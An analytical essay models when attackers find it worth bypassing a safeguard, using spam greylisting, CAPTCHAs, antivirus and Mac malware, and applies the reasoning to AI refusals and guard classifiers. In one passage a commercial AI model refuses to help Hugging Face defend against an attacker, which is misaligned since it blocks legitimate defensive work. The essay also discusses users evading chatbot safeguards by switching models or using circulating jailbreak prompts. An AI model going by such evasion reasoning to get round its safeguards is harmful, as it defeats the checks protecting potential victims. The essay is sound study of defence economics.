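# Adoption thresholds at which adversaries adapt to AI safeguards

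## What adoption share means and why it could matter

Some technical defences against abuse work well partly because few people use them, so attackers have had little reason to look for a way around them. People have long asked how common such a defence can become before attackers bother to defeat it, first about spam filters, antivirus software and ad blockers, and more recently about the protections on AI systems.

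An early case is greylisting, a spam filter that answers every unknown sender with a temporary error. Ordinary mail software tries again later, but most spam programs in 2003 did not. Harris (2003), in *The Next Step in Fighting Spam*, reported blocking more than 97% of spam this way. Two days later, the blog jmason.ie (2003) objected that the method would work only until it was widely adopted and spammers added a retry.

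Some spammers eventually adapted to greylisting. *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*, by Pagani, De Astis and colleagues, tested samples of the four malware families behind 93% of the spam that botnets (networks of hijacked computers) sent in 2014. Kelihos, which sent 36% of botnet spam, tried again after at least 300 seconds, the default delay in popular greylisting software. It waited that long even when the test server's delay was set to five seconds. Cutwail and two versions of Darkmailer, which together sent about 57% of botnet spam, failed to deliver any messages.

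A safeguard is a technical measure, such as greylisting, meant to stop or detect a harmful or unwanted use, attack or behaviour. An adversary is anyone who gains by getting past a safeguard, lawfully or not, such as a spammer or a publisher fighting ad blockers. A bypass is a reusable method of getting past a safeguard, and the bypass cost is what it takes to find or buy one, before any use. The adoption share is the fraction of relevant users, machines, sites or services that run the safeguard. The adaptation threshold is the adoption share above which a bypass earns more than it costs.

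The blog essay *Tempfailing for spam* has a plausible explanation for why most spammers didn't retry, even though retrying must have been easy to program. A spammer has limited time and bandwidth, and a second attempt at one address uses as much of both as a first attempt at the next address on the list. Retrying therefore gains the spammer nothing while most addresses have no greylisting. Once most of them have it, the next address will probably defer the message too, so retrying becomes worthwhile. If this explanation is right, an easy bypass can go unused for years, as long as unprotected targets are plentiful.

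### Ignoring, moving on and adapting

An adversary who meets a safeguard can ignore it and accept that some attempts will fail. The spam programs of 2003 did this when they went on to the next address, which they would have mailed anyway. The adversary can instead move to an unprotected target or service without changing method, which is displacement, or change method to get past the safeguard, which is adaptation. Criminologists use "displacement" more broadly. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* applies the term to shifts of time, place, target, tactic and offence. What it calls tactical displacement is adaptation as defined here.

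The three responses have different observable effects. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 mail servers each get 200 spam messages a day, and 100 of them install a filter that stops nine in ten.

| Spammers' response | Sent to each protected server | Delivered there | Sent to each unprotected server |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (no filter) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Ignore the filter | 200 | 20 | 200 |
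| Displacement | 20 | 2 | 220 |
| Adaptation | 200 | 180 | 200 |

Displacement pleases server owners most but provides the weakest evidence about whether the filter works. Suppose the filter were replaced with one that blocks nothing but that spammers avoid for some reason. Each protected server would still receive 20 spam messages a day, the same number as with a good filter that spammers ignore. Counting spam on the protected servers alone therefore can't distinguish the useless filter from the good one. The pass rate can, because the useless filter lets through everything that reaches it.

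The count on the unprotected servers would also help, but only a little. At 10% adoption, mail displaced from the protected servers spreads over nine times as many unprotected ones and raises their load by a tenth, which ordinary fluctuation could easily hide. With half the servers protected, the same displacement from each protected server would raise the load on the other half from 200 to 380. Displacement is therefore hardest to see when a safeguard is new and rare. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* similarly warns police analysts that if the comparison area is too large, crime that has moved into it can't be distinguished from the crime already there.

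*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) is an economic model of attackers choosing among many defenders. In the model, each defender's spending displaces attackers onto other defenders, so the private return on defence is higher than the return to society as a whole.

Attackers can also appear to adapt when only the mix of attackers has changed. The blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice reports a count of the hosts that a greylisting server turned away and that never came back. They were about two thirds of the total over a year, but only about half in a single week. The blog attributes the difference to the shutdown during the year of several botnets that evidently did not retry. Their disappearance would lower the share even if no remaining sender changed its method.

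### Victims' safeguards and providers' safeguards

Adoption share matters in quite different ways for victim-side and provider-side safeguards. Greylisting is a victim-side safeguard because the people who would receive the spam run it. Antivirus software is another. A provider-side safeguard, such as a chatbot's refusals, belongs to the service that an adversary wants to misuse.

When potential victims adopt a safeguard, the effect on an attacker depends largely on how the cost of the attack grows with the number of targets. A scalable attack can reach many targets at little extra cost for each. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives phishing, viruses and worms as examples. An attacker who lives off these attacks loses income with each new adopter. If 60% of equally lucrative targets install a safeguard that works, the attacker loses about 60% of that income, and a single bypass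 would restore it all. A targeted attack is tailored to one chosen victim. The attacker cares whether that victim runs the safeguard, but cares little how many others do unless wide adoption has led someone to sell a ready-made bypass.

Herley argues more broadly that financially motivated attackers are few compared with Internet users and must make a profit on average, so most assets escape harm because nobody attacks them, even when their defences are weak. Likewise, a safeguard may have a good record because it is rarely attacked, even if it is weak.

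Even if nine in ten AI providers adopt safeguards, a person who wants a chatbot's help with something harmful may be almost as likely to get it, because they need only one service that complies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT, in mid-October 2025, to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, and OpenAI's investigators found matching memes and hashtags online. Elsewhere the user mentioned locally run Chinese models, but there is no proof that one of them took over the planning.

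Lawful users also switch models. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, turned to GLM 5.2 after a commercial model refused to help it fight off an attacker, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Anyone can download GLM 5.2's weights.

The alternatives are not all equally good, which limits displacement. ReliaQuest, a security firm that monitors dark-web forums, finds that criminals weigh capability, reliability, cost and control when they choose a model. Prompts for getting round the guardrails of Claude, Grok and ChatGPT still circulate there because some users want the better output. For a refused user, then, the quality gap between the service that refuses and the best one that doesn't is what matters. The share of providers with safeguards is a poor measure of that gap, because a single capable open-weight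 model could matter more than dozens of services that refuse.

Several AI safeguards recur in the evidence:

- Refusal training, on the provider's side, gets a model to decline harmful requests.
- Guard classifiers, also on the provider's side, are separate models that screen what goes into a chatbot and what comes out.
- Scraper blocks keep automated programs from copying a website. Anubis, for instance, makes each visiting browser do a small calculation first. The sites that would lose their content run them.
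- AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a passage, usually for teachers, editors or others who would rather not be fooled.
- AI malware scanners use a trained model to judge whether a file or a piece of code is malicious, and protect whoever would otherwise install it.

### Which share, and who knows it

"Market share" can mean the share of a platform under attack, such as the fraction of computers that are Macs, or the share of a safeguard, such as the fraction of computers with antivirus software. The two are easy to confuse. A larger platform gives attackers more potential victims, while a more widely used safeguard leaves them fewer unprotected computers but makes bypassing it more valuable.

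Arce (2026), in *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities*, models hackers who target a platform more as its share grows, whatever its defences. The best-known number in the field is also a platform share. It comes from a 2008 paper by Adam O'Donnell, who used game theory to work out when criminals would turn from Windows to Macs. Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* reported the answer as a Mac share of around 16%, provided that antivirus software caught about 80% of attacks on PCs. Because the 16% is a share of computers and the 80% is a detection rate, the result doesn't tell us how widely antivirus software must be adopted before attackers adapt to it.

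The two shares merge when a safeguard comes built into a platform. CAPTCHAs, the tests that ask visitors to read distorted letters, are an example. In Coding Horror's *CAPTCHA Effectiveness*, the programmer Jeff Atwood reported that his blog's CAPTCHA used the same word every time and still stopped 99.9% of comment spam. A reader who ran a phpBB forum replied that the default CAPTCHA had made no difference to his spam, but that adding a box with the instruction to type 1234 had blocked 99.99% of it. Both figures are the site owners' own tallies. Still, a test that any programmer could beat in minutes did far better than the standard one, so the strength of the test can't explain the difference. Atwood's explanation, in Coding Horror's *CAPTCHA is dead, long live CAPTCHA*, was that people build tools to break particular CAPTCHAs and won't customize one where there is little money to be made.

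The default phpBB test is an example of monoculture, a state in which most deployments run the same product, so one flaw affects most of them. How much protection a deployment gets from using a different safeguard depends on transfer, the extent to which a bypass made for one safeguard also works on another. Another commenter at Coding Horror quoted the documentation of PWNtcha, a CAPTCHA-breaking toolkit that has a recipe for each CAPTCHA on its list and doesn't work on any others. An unusual setting only slowed the Kelihos malware, however. When Pagani and colleagues raised the greylisting delay from 300 seconds to six hours, the malware kept trying and eventually got its messages through.

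A related idea is correlated failure, in which two safeguards fail on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Pagani and colleagues happened to find the opposite when they also tested nolisting, in which a domain advertises a dead primary mail server and a working secondary one in the hope that spam programs will try only the first. Kelihos got past greylisting but not nolisting, and the reverse was true of Cutwail and both versions of Darkmailer, so a server using both defenses would have stopped all four.

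Adversaries act on what they believe the adoption share to be, and they may be wrong. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) simulates defenders who all follow a rule for deciding which software flaws to repair first, and varies only the attacker's belief about how many follow it. In one setting, repairing flaws already known to be under attack did better while the attacker believed that few defenders followed the rule. Above a believed share of about 43% (95% interval 32% to 54%), repairing by published score did better. The inputs are synthetic, so the 43% is not an estimate for any real network. The more general finding is that the better defence can change with the attacker's belief alone.

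### What a good test would need

To find an adaptation threshold, a researcher would need repeated measurements of the adoption share and the date of the first adaptation, to know the share when adversaries changed their method. The researcher would also need a comparison safeguard that stayed rare over the same period. If adversaries beat the rare safeguard just as quickly, adoption probably didn't cause them to adapt. Displacing attacks can look like preventing them, so the researcher should also count attacks in the places where adversaries might have gone, both before and after the safeguard is introduced. In the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's worked example, crimes fall from 200 to 100 in the treated area but rise from 100 to 150 in a neighbouring area, which halves the gain.

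Greylisting does badly against this list. Pagani and colleagues could not measure its adoption because testing for it requires a valid address, as servers normally reject mail for unknown recipients before greylisting applies. Spammers may have had a better idea of adoption because they own long lists of valid addresses. The available evidence consists only of milestones. *List of black and grey, and the sticky tarpit* records that the OpenBSD operating system's spam filter gained greylisting in May 2004 and later turned it on by default. It also expresses some amazement that spammers had been so slow to adapt. The first botnet to retry delivery has no firm date either.

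Nolisting might serve as a rare comparison, and it complicates the idea of a simple adoption threshold. Pagani and colleagues found it on 0.52% of domains, yet malware responsible for more than half of botnet spam got past it. Darkmailer did so without adapting, because it follows the mail standard, which tells a sender to try the secondary server when the primary is down. Cutwail skips the primary, which may be a response to nolisting or an older spammer practice of targeting backup servers in the hope of weaker filtering. The 0.52% may also understate how much nolisting mattered to spammers, since it counts every domain equally and the adopters included one of the fifteen most popular domains in the world. A share weighted by mailboxes would be a better measure for adversaries who seek volume.

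## Models of when evading a safeguard pays

An adaptation threshold is a break-even point. In the simplest model, an attacker compares what a bypass earns with what it costs. The attacker can send the same attack to N targets, each worth an average of v dollars a month when no target has any protection. A share a of the targets run a safeguard that blocks a fraction d of the attacks on them. For K dollars, the attacker can build or buy a bypass that restores a fraction r of the blocked attacks and works for T months, until the safeguard's makers fix the flaw.

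The safeguard takes a·N·v·d dollars a month from the attacker. The bypass recovers a fraction r of that for T months, so it pays when

a · N · v · d · r · T > K,

which puts the threshold at

a* = K / (N · v · d · r · T).

Suppose an attacker has a million targets, each worth a cent a month, and so earns $10,000 a month before anyone installs the safeguard. The safeguard blocks 90% of attacks, and a bypass restores half of the blocked attacks for two months. If everyone ran the safeguard, the bypass would earn $10,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 2, or $9,000. At lower adoption it earns proportionally less, so a bypass that costs $900 pays once adoption passes 10%, and one that costs $90 pays above 1%. A bypass that costs more than $9,000 doesn't pay even at full adoption.

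These inputs are invented, but some real prices give a sense of scale. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* put the cost of buying new malware at hundreds or even thousands of dollars, so $900 is a reasonable K. The value of a target is harder to estimate. Herley cites a market that paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. To average a cent per target per month at those prices, an attacker would have to infect and sell between one in eighteen and one in ten targets every month. If only one in a thousand succumbs, the adoption threshold for even the $90 bypass is between 56% and 100%. The same bypass can have a threshold near zero or near one, depending on a success rate that outsiders rarely know. The inequality is much more useful for working out which way a change moves the threshold than for estimating its value.

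The lifetime of a bypass may also depend on adoption. Herley points out that attacks on millions of people are very visible, which alerts defenders and attracts rival attackers. Defenders probably notice and fix a bypass sooner when the safeguard is popular than when it is obscure. If each doubling of the adoption share halved the lifetime T, a bypass would be worth the same at every level of adoption.

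### Shared costs and valuable victims

Attackers can split the cost of a bypass. A $9,000 bypass is worthless to the single attacker above, but if ten such attackers share it, each pays $900 and the threshold is 10%. With a hundred, each pays $90 and the threshold is 1%. This assumes each attacker has a separate million targets. If a hundred attackers all work the same million, each earns a hundredth as much from the bypass, so sharing the cost gains them nothing.

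A seller may also charge each buyer more than an equal share of the cost. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the published version of the essay, Herley thinks specialists who sell services to other criminals probably capture much of the value. A seller with no competitors could charge each buyer close to what the bypass is worth to them, and the threshold would then fall by less than if buyers split the cost equally.

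Adoption hardly matters when a single victim is worth more to an attacker than the bypass costs. Suppose a company's data would bring an attacker $10,000, and its safeguard blocks nine attempts in ten. A $900 bypass that lets half of the blocked attempts through is then worth an expected $4,500 against that company alone, however many other companies use the safeguard.

### Limited capacity and visible protection

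So far the attacker has been able to reach everybody. Suppose instead that the attacker can reach only 200,000 of the million targets in a month, and can see beforehand who runs the safeguard. Up to 80% adoption, at least 200,000 targets lack the safeguard, so the attacker can attack only them and would gain nothing from a bypass, however cheap it was.

Past 80% the attacker runs short of unprotected targets and has to fill the remaining capacity with protected ones. Each protected target is worth an extra 0.9 cents over the two months if the attacker has the bypass. A $900 bypass therefore needs 100,000 of them to break even, and the attacker reaches that number at 90% adoption. In general, with capacity M, the threshold becomes

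a* = 1 − M/N + K / (N · v · d · r · T).

The new threshold is the old one plus the share of targets that the attacker can't reach anyway. Even at full adoption, the bypass would bring in only $1,800, so a bypass that costs more than that never pays off.

The result changes a lot if the attacker can't see who has the safeguard. A share *a* of the 200,000 targets will then have it. Blocked attacks reduce the attacker's income as soon as anyone adopts the safeguard, and the threshold is K / (M · v · d · r · T).

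| Attacker | Threshold when K = $900 | Threshold when K = $90 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches all 1,000,000 targets | 10% | 1% |
| Reaches 200,000 and sees who is protected | 90% | 81% |
| Reaches 200,000 and can't see who is protected | 50% | 5% |

Visible protection therefore delays adaptation, because attackers can switch to people without the safeguard, who then receive all the attacks. Hidden protection avoids concentrating attacks on them, but it makes a cheap bypass worthwhile much earlier.

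An attacker's capacity can be limited by something other than bandwidth. Herley argues that someone who steals bank passwords is short of money mules, the people who receive a reversible transfer from the victim's account and send the money on irreversibly. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before they start to bounce. A thief who already has more passwords than mules can use gains nothing from bypassing a safeguard to get more passwords, whatever share of the public it protects.

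Greylisting falls between the visible and hidden cases, because a spammer learns that a server uses it only by trying to deliver a message. Suppose a spammer has a fixed number of delivery attempts a day and an endless list of addresses, and let a be the share of those addresses on servers that greylist. A spammer who never retries delivers 1 − a messages per attempt. One who always retries needs an average of 1 + a attempts for each delivery, so delivers 1/(1 + a) per attempt. Retrying raises the rate from 0.90 to about 0.91 at 10% adoption, and from 0.50 to 0.67, a third more mail, at 50% adoption. The advantage grows roughly with the square of the adoption share, so it stays negligible while adoption is low. This supports the blog essay on tempfailing in its explanation of why spammers were so slow to program a retry, without assuming that the programming took any money or effort.

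### Scalable and targeted attacks

Herley starts by including the cost of each attempt, which the inequality above left out. For an attack to be profitable, the average gain must exceed the average cost over all attempts, including failures, and the costs include finding victims and turning access into cash. If any step takes effort on each victim, the cost rises in proportion to the number attacked. Herley therefore counts scalable attacks as a minority of the known types, although they're the ones everybody sees.

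Florêncio and Herley conclude in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that an attacker who targets everyone at once faces the total effort of all users rather than each user's weakest point, because the total determines the average return. For example, a dog's name may open the occasional bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than they're worth.

By the same reasoning, adopters can protect people who never install the safeguard. Suppose the attacker who can reach a million targets worth a cent each per month must also spend 0.4 cents a month to attack each one. If the safeguard blocks 90% of attacks, the average return per target falls to 0.4 cents when two thirds of the targets have it. Above that share, an attacker who can't tell which targets have the safeguard and has no bypass loses money and should stop attacking.

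In this setting, the bypass's value rises with adoption up to two thirds, where it is worth $6,000 over its two months, then falls to $3,000 at full adoption. Above two thirds, an attacker without the bypass would quit and earn nothing, while one with it would still lose half of the blocked attacks, and more attacks are blocked as adoption rises. A $5,000 bypass would therefore pay only between about 56% and 78% adoption. In principle, a safeguard might become safe again if enough people ran it, but only if the bypass were costly and rather ineffective. A bypass that restored every blocked attack would be worth $12,000 at any adoption share above two thirds.

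Targeted attackers must also find someone worth the effort. Herley's 2010 paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that they need value to be visible and concentrated in a few people, because they reach far fewer victims than mass attackers do. In the later essay's example, if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the attacker must find an observable sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among the rest. For comparison, Herley notes that a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as likely for a woman with cancer as for one without.

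Other people's adoption can therefore affect even a targeted attacker who is still choosing a victim. Suppose one person in 1,000 is worth attacking, and then 90% of people install an effective safeguard that outsiders can't see. Only one in 10,000 is now worth attacking, so the sign the attacker uses to pick victims must be ten times as informative as before. Once the attacker has settled on a victim whose value is obvious, such as a bank or a ministry, other people's adoption doesn't protect that victim.

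### When the safeguard belongs to the service

None of these formulas fits a provider-side safeguard, because an adversary needs only one service that will comply with the request. The adversary weighs the money and effort of a bypass against the money, effort and loss of quality involved in switching to another service.

Suppose a job is worth $100 to a user if the best service does it, $90 if the second-best does and $60 if an unguarded model on the user's own computer does. Switching is free, and bypassing the safeguard of either leading service costs $30. If only the best service has a safeguard, the user switches to the second-best and loses $10 of value. If both have safeguards, switching to the local model would lose $40, so the user pays $30 to bypass the best service's safeguard. Fifty weaker services could then add safeguards without changing this decision. In this example, adoption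 changes the user's choice only when it removes the best remaining alternative, so its effect comes in jumps that depend on which provider adopts.

Varshney and Wu (2026), in *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture*, derive a condition of the same form for attacks on mobile networks. Their attacker can use an existing route into the network or develop a new one, which is worthwhile only if it costs less than its advantage over the best existing route. That advantage grows as defenders improve detection on the existing routes. In a simulation with made-up values, the most the attacker would spend on a new route rose by 36%, from 0.824 to 1.124 in the model's units. Closing off easy alternatives thus pushes determined adversaries towards bypasses in networks, as it does with chatbots.

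### O'Donnell and the Mac

O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, models displacement alone, from Windows to Macs. Let f be the Macs' share of all computers. O'Donnell assumed that every other computer runs antivirus software, which detects a fraction d of new malware, and that no Mac does. Malware for Windows then succeeds on a fraction (1 − f)(1 − d) of all computers, and malware for Macs on a fraction f. The two are equally profitable when

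f = (1 − f)(1 − d), which gives f* = (1 − d)/(2 − d).

At O'Donnell's assumed detection rate of 80%, the threshold is one sixth, which is the source of the widely quoted 16%. Andy Greenberg of Forbes repeated the calculation in 2012, after Mac malware had spread earlier than predicted. He used a detection rate of 93%, roughly that of the worst product in a recent test, and got 6.5%. The best product in the same test detected 99.7%, which would put the threshold at 0.3%. The threshold varies so much because attackers on Windows profit only from the attacks that antivirus software misses, and a few more percentage points of detection can eliminate most of those.

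Attackers in O'Donnell's model choose only which kind of computer to attack and never try to bypass the antivirus software, so the 16% is a threshold for moving to an undefended platform. The model therefore omits an option that could gain them much more. Suppose Macs have a 10% share and antivirus software detects 93% of attacks on Windows. Windows malware then succeeds on 6.3% of all computers and Mac malware on 10%, so the attackers move to Macs. If a bypass restored half of the blocked attacks on Windows, they would succeed on 48%. Moving gains them less than four percentage points, while the bypass gains them about 42. If both lasted equally long, attackers could spend eleven times as much on the bypass as on the move and still gain as much per dollar.

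The model also leaves out partial adoption, but it is easy to add. If only a share a of Windows users run antivirus software, the detection rate d becomes a·d. If half of them run software with an 80% detection rate, criminals would stay with Windows until Macs had 37.5% of the market. With Macs at 10% and a detection rate of 93%, criminals would move only once about 96% of Windows users had antivirus software, so a small share of unprotected users would be enough to keep them on Windows.

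O'Donnell admitted to Greenberg that the model was oversimplified. It ignores the time it takes to learn to write for another system, and it assigns the same value to a grandmother's PC as to the controls of an Iranian centrifuge. The assumption that Mac users had no antivirus software was rough but had some basis. Rik Farrow asked a number of security specialists about it for ;login:'s *Musings* (2012) and found that most of them ran no antivirus software on their own Macs. The Mac's share was also uncertain. Engadget's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* gave 9.7% of new sales for late 2010, but between 11.7% and 17.6% of web visitors in the United States, Canada and several European countries in early 2011. The Mac was well short of O'Donnell's threshold by share of sales, but had arguably crossed it in some countries by share of web visitors.

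### Arce's models of users and attackers

O'Donnell took the platforms' shares as given. Arce (2016), in *Malware and Market Share*, the workshop version of a model published in 2018, lets users choose as well. Platform 1 has a share s of users and stops a fraction p of attacks, and platform 2 has the rest and stops a fraction q. Users want to be where the other users are, but they lose that benefit if malware gets through. Attackers also want to be where the users are. They will divide their efforts between the platforms only if both pay equally well, which requires

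s²(1 − p) = (1 − s)²(1 − q).

The ratio of the two shares, s/(1 − s), is therefore the square root of (1 − q)/(1 − p). Because of the square root, halving the fraction of attacks that get through raises a platform's ratio of shares by only about 41%. The square root arises because the share counts twice, once as the chance that users are on the platform and again as the size of the prize there. O'Donnell's comparison counts the share only once, so it has no square root. Arce concludes that a leading platform must keep increasing its investment in security to hold its market share.

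The odder result is that improving a platform's security can increase its share of attackers. If both platforms stop 40% of attacks, they split the users and the attackers evenly. If platform 1 then improves to 60%, its share of users rises to 55%, but its share of attackers rises to 92%. Arce attributes this to better security attracting users, who attract attackers. The shift is so large because users must find the two platforms equally attractive in this type of equilibrium. If the safer and larger platform didn't also draw many more attacks, everyone would join it.

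This equilibrium exists only if neither platform is too much safer than the other. Arce requires that 1 − p exceed p(1 − q) and that 1 − q exceed q(1 − p). Together with the square-root rule, these conditions keep the larger platform below about 59% of the market. Android and iOS fit, at 41% and 32% of phones and tablets in the figures that Arce quotes. Windows, at about 91% of PCs, is far above that limit, so the model can't explain the case that first made people ask about malware and market share.

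Arce says it is well known that malware writers try to defeat McAfee's and Norton's antivirus products and leave free ones alone, because the commercial products have large market shares. The threshold inequality would predict this, but Arce gives no source for the claim.

In Arce's 2026 model, the platforms are players too. Each platform chooses how intensively to monitor for attacks, users choose a platform, and attackers choose a target. An attacker gains the value at stake if the target is unmonitored and loses the same amount if it is monitored. Every attack also has a cost.

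In Arce's model, attackers favour a platform more as its market share grows only if monitoring is weak enough, although Arce's summary says that targeting rises with share whatever the defences. If a breach of either platform is worth $100 and an attack costs $10, the two monitoring probabilities must add up to less than 0.9. This condition holds at 40% monitoring on each platform but fails at 50%. A larger share makes an attack more likely to find users on the platform, which is attractive only if attacks pay on average. Arce's formal result leaves open whether targeting rises or falls with share. Arce concludes that it rises from a survey of empirical studies, and reports none that found the opposite. One study found that websites were more likely to be compromised if they ran a content management system with a large market share. Most of the others compare large or well-known firms with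 smaller ones. The large or well-known firms may attract attackers because they are rich, so these studies are weak evidence about the effect of software's market share.

In this model, better defence deters attackers directly, but it also attracts users, who in turn attract attackers. Arce doesn't determine which effect is larger, because the method gives only the direction of each incentive. Arce expects AI to make both monitoring and attacking cheaper, which would give platforms reason to monitor more and attackers reason to attack more. Again, the model doesn't show which increase would be larger. In the threshold inequality, cheaper attack tools lower K, and faster detection and repair shorten T. If both fell tenfold, the threshold would not change.

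In both of Arce's models, as in O'Donnell's, attackers choose where to strike but cannot invest in a better method against a given defence. A finding that attacks follow market share is therefore evidence about targeting, but it doesn't establish that attackers will invest in beating a safeguard once it becomes popular. That investment also depends on K, r and T.

### Attackers with different costs

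A sharp threshold requires identical attackers. In O'Donnell's model, all criminals face the same returns, so they all switch to attacking Macs at the same market share. In Arce's model, attackers can split between two platforms, and Arce takes the split to represent differences among attackers that the model doesn't explicitly include.

In the first example, a bypass earns $9,000 at full adoption. If eight attackers differ in skill, so that a bypass costs them $90, $180, $360 and so on, doubling up to $11,520, then the first seven adapt at adoption shares of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, and the eighth never does. At 5% adoption three of them have adapted, and at 20% five have. Someone who recorded the attacks would see evasion become gradually more common as adoption rose, with no sudden break. Differences in what a target is worth to each attacker would smooth the curve further. So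 would a dislike of new work, which acts like a higher K and makes some attackers wait past the point where a bypass would pay.

Varshney and Wu find a similar pattern when they vary the quality of the defence instead of its adoption. They simulate ten types of attacker with different fixed costs. Four of the ten can profit from the existing routes into the network when detection is weak, and none can when detection is five times as effective. Their proof that better defence never brings a deterred attacker back assumes that those costs stay constant, so it doesn't cover a new tool that lowers them for everyone.

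The sale of bypasses can make the rise in evasion abrupt again. If the most skilled of the eight attackers builds a bypass for $90 and sells copies at $45, the other seven all have a threshold of 0.5%. At 1% adoption, all seven would start evading the safeguard as soon as the copies went on sale. The timing of that jump would depend on when the seller entered the market, but a researcher who looked only at the adoption share could easily mistake it for a threshold. Dividing the same users among several products would hurt the seller, because each bypass would work on fewer targets.

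## What malware records show about operating systems and antivirus

Macs are the longest-running test of the idea that attackers follow market share. For years, attackers mostly left them alone. O'Donnell's model predicted that this would change when Macs reached a market share of about 16%, but a large outbreak occurred in 2012, before they had reached that level.

The malware was Flashback, a Trojan horse, meaning a program that poses as something harmless. According to TechRadar's *Macs and malware*, early versions asked users to install a fake Adobe Flash plug-in. The 2012 version used a flaw in Java to infect Macs through hacked websites, without users having to agree to anything. The Conversation put the number of infected Macs at more than 650,000. The antivirus firms Dr Web and Kaspersky estimated 600,000 and 700,000 respectively.

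MacSurfer gave the Mac's market share at the time as 11%, probably for the US. Scientific American gave it as a little over 10% in the US and only about 7% worldwide. Flashback came early by either the US or the worldwide figure.

O'Donnell's explanation was that Windows antivirus software had improved beyond the model's 80% detection rate, which made Macs attractive to attackers sooner. By the model's formula, Macs become attractive at an 11% share once antivirus software stops about 88% of new malware, and at a 7% share once it stops about 92.5%. The worst product in the test that MacSurfer cited detected 93%, which is high enough for the explanation to work at both shares.

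However, it depends heavily on that test, which used a fixed collection of 300,000 samples. The model requires the detection rate for malware that is new when it reaches the user. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) cites a 2011 field study in which commercial antivirus software stopped 62% of malware at first exposure and up to another 16.5% within a month. With a 62% detection rate, the threshold would be about 28%, and the model would be even further off on Flashback.

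A lower threshold also makes it harder to explain why Macs had so little malware for years. The 93% detection rate implies a threshold of 6.5%. Macs had passed that by early 2009, when they made up 7.4% of sales in Gartner figures quoted by Engadget, but Flashback came three years later. The model also predicts that every criminal will abandon Windows once Macs pass the threshold, which didn't happen. Kaspersky's count of Mac malware rose from almost nothing in 2003 to only about 250 by April 2012.

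Flashback suggested that Macs could be worth attacking even at a low market share. Symantec estimated that its controllers generated $14,000 in three weeks from hijacked advertisements while using less than 2% of the infected machines, according to *Security Firm Symantec Analyzes the Profitability of the OSX Flashback Botnet* (2012). With 650,000 infections, that is at least a dollar for each machine they used, several times the 10 to 18 cents that an infected computer sold for in the market Herley cites. However, the controllers apparently never received the money, so the estimate is of what they could have earned.

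### Tools, users and the systems themselves

Antti Tikkanen of the antivirus firm F-Secure told Scientific American that attacks on Macs stayed rare because there was no real market in Mac malware or in tools for writing it, so each attacker had to build everything from scratch. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, similarly pointed to inertia, since Windows had markets, infrastructure and published techniques that had taken years to build up. On this account, market share affects attacks slowly, because it first has to attract people who make tools.

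The timing fits reasonably well. In 2011, a year before Flashback, Computerwoche reported that Weyland-Yutani Bot was being sold. The security firm CSIS called it the first kit for building Mac malware.

Apple's delay in fixing a Java flaw also helped Flashback, independently of market share. Java runs on both Windows and Macs, and Oracle had already fixed the flaw. Apple insisted on issuing its own version of the fix, which took 48 days longer by MacSurfer's count, or about three months by Scientific American's. During that time, attackers could still use the publicly known flaw on Macs. In the threshold model, the delay lowered the cost of an attack while the number of targets stayed about the same.

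Users' habits could have made Macs either easier or harder to attack than PCs. Few Mac users ran antivirus software, which made them easier targets. But The Conversation argued that businesses had once bought a larger share of Macs than of PCs, and that businesses had been more diligent about updates than home users.

The experts also disagreed about whether Macs were safer by design. TechRadar noted that Windows programs had until recently run with administrator rights by default, while Mac programs had not. Tikkanen saw little difference between the current systems, and Savage thought Apple had consistently trailed Microsoft in adopting standard protections. Engadget had argued in 2011 that as Microsoft closed the easily exploited holes in Windows, malware authors turned to tricking people into installing malware, and Mac users were just as easy to trick. This could reconcile the views,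 since the Mac's design may have protected it for years but no longer mattered once attackers relied on tricking users.

A single outbreak isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because the Mac's share was rising, the first kits were appearing, Windows was getting harder to attack and Apple was late with a fix, all within about two years.

### The Mac record up to 2026

Macs are now considerably more common. Jamf's *Security 360* (2026) puts their market share in 2025 at nearly 10%, up 16.4% in a year. Counts of web visits give higher figures. The analytics firm StatCounter lists Macs under two labels, and its August 2025 figures for them, quoted in Marist University's *The State of macOS Malware in 2025*, add up to 13.5%. By June 2026 the total was 16.4%, although StatCounter could not identify the operating system for a fifth of visits.

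By that last measure, Macs have reached O'Donnell's 16%, but criminals have not abandoned Windows. MacTech (2025), summarizing a report by the Mac security firm Moonlock, describes the criminal economy around Macs as rapidly catching up with the one around Windows, which implies it is still behind.

Mac malware has grown. Patrick Wardle, a researcher who publishes a yearly catalogue of it, counted 22 new families in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *22 New Mac Malware Families Seen in 2024*. That was about the same as in 2023 and well above the counts for 2021 and 2022. MacTech reports that known variants of Mac backdoors rose by 67% in 2025, and variants of infostealers, which copy passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, rose by 17%.

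The number of malware variants is a poor measure of how many people are attacking Macs, because criminals evade detection by using automated tools to produce hundreds of versions of the same malware. A better scanner could raise the count by forcing them to make more versions.

Jamf's figures show what kinds of malware made up the attacks on the Macs it monitors:

| Share of Mac malware attacks | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
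|---|---|---|---|
| Infostealers | 0.25% | 28.4% | 33.5% |
| Trojans | 18.0% | 16.6% | 50.3% |
| Adware | 36.8% | 28.1% | 5.1% |
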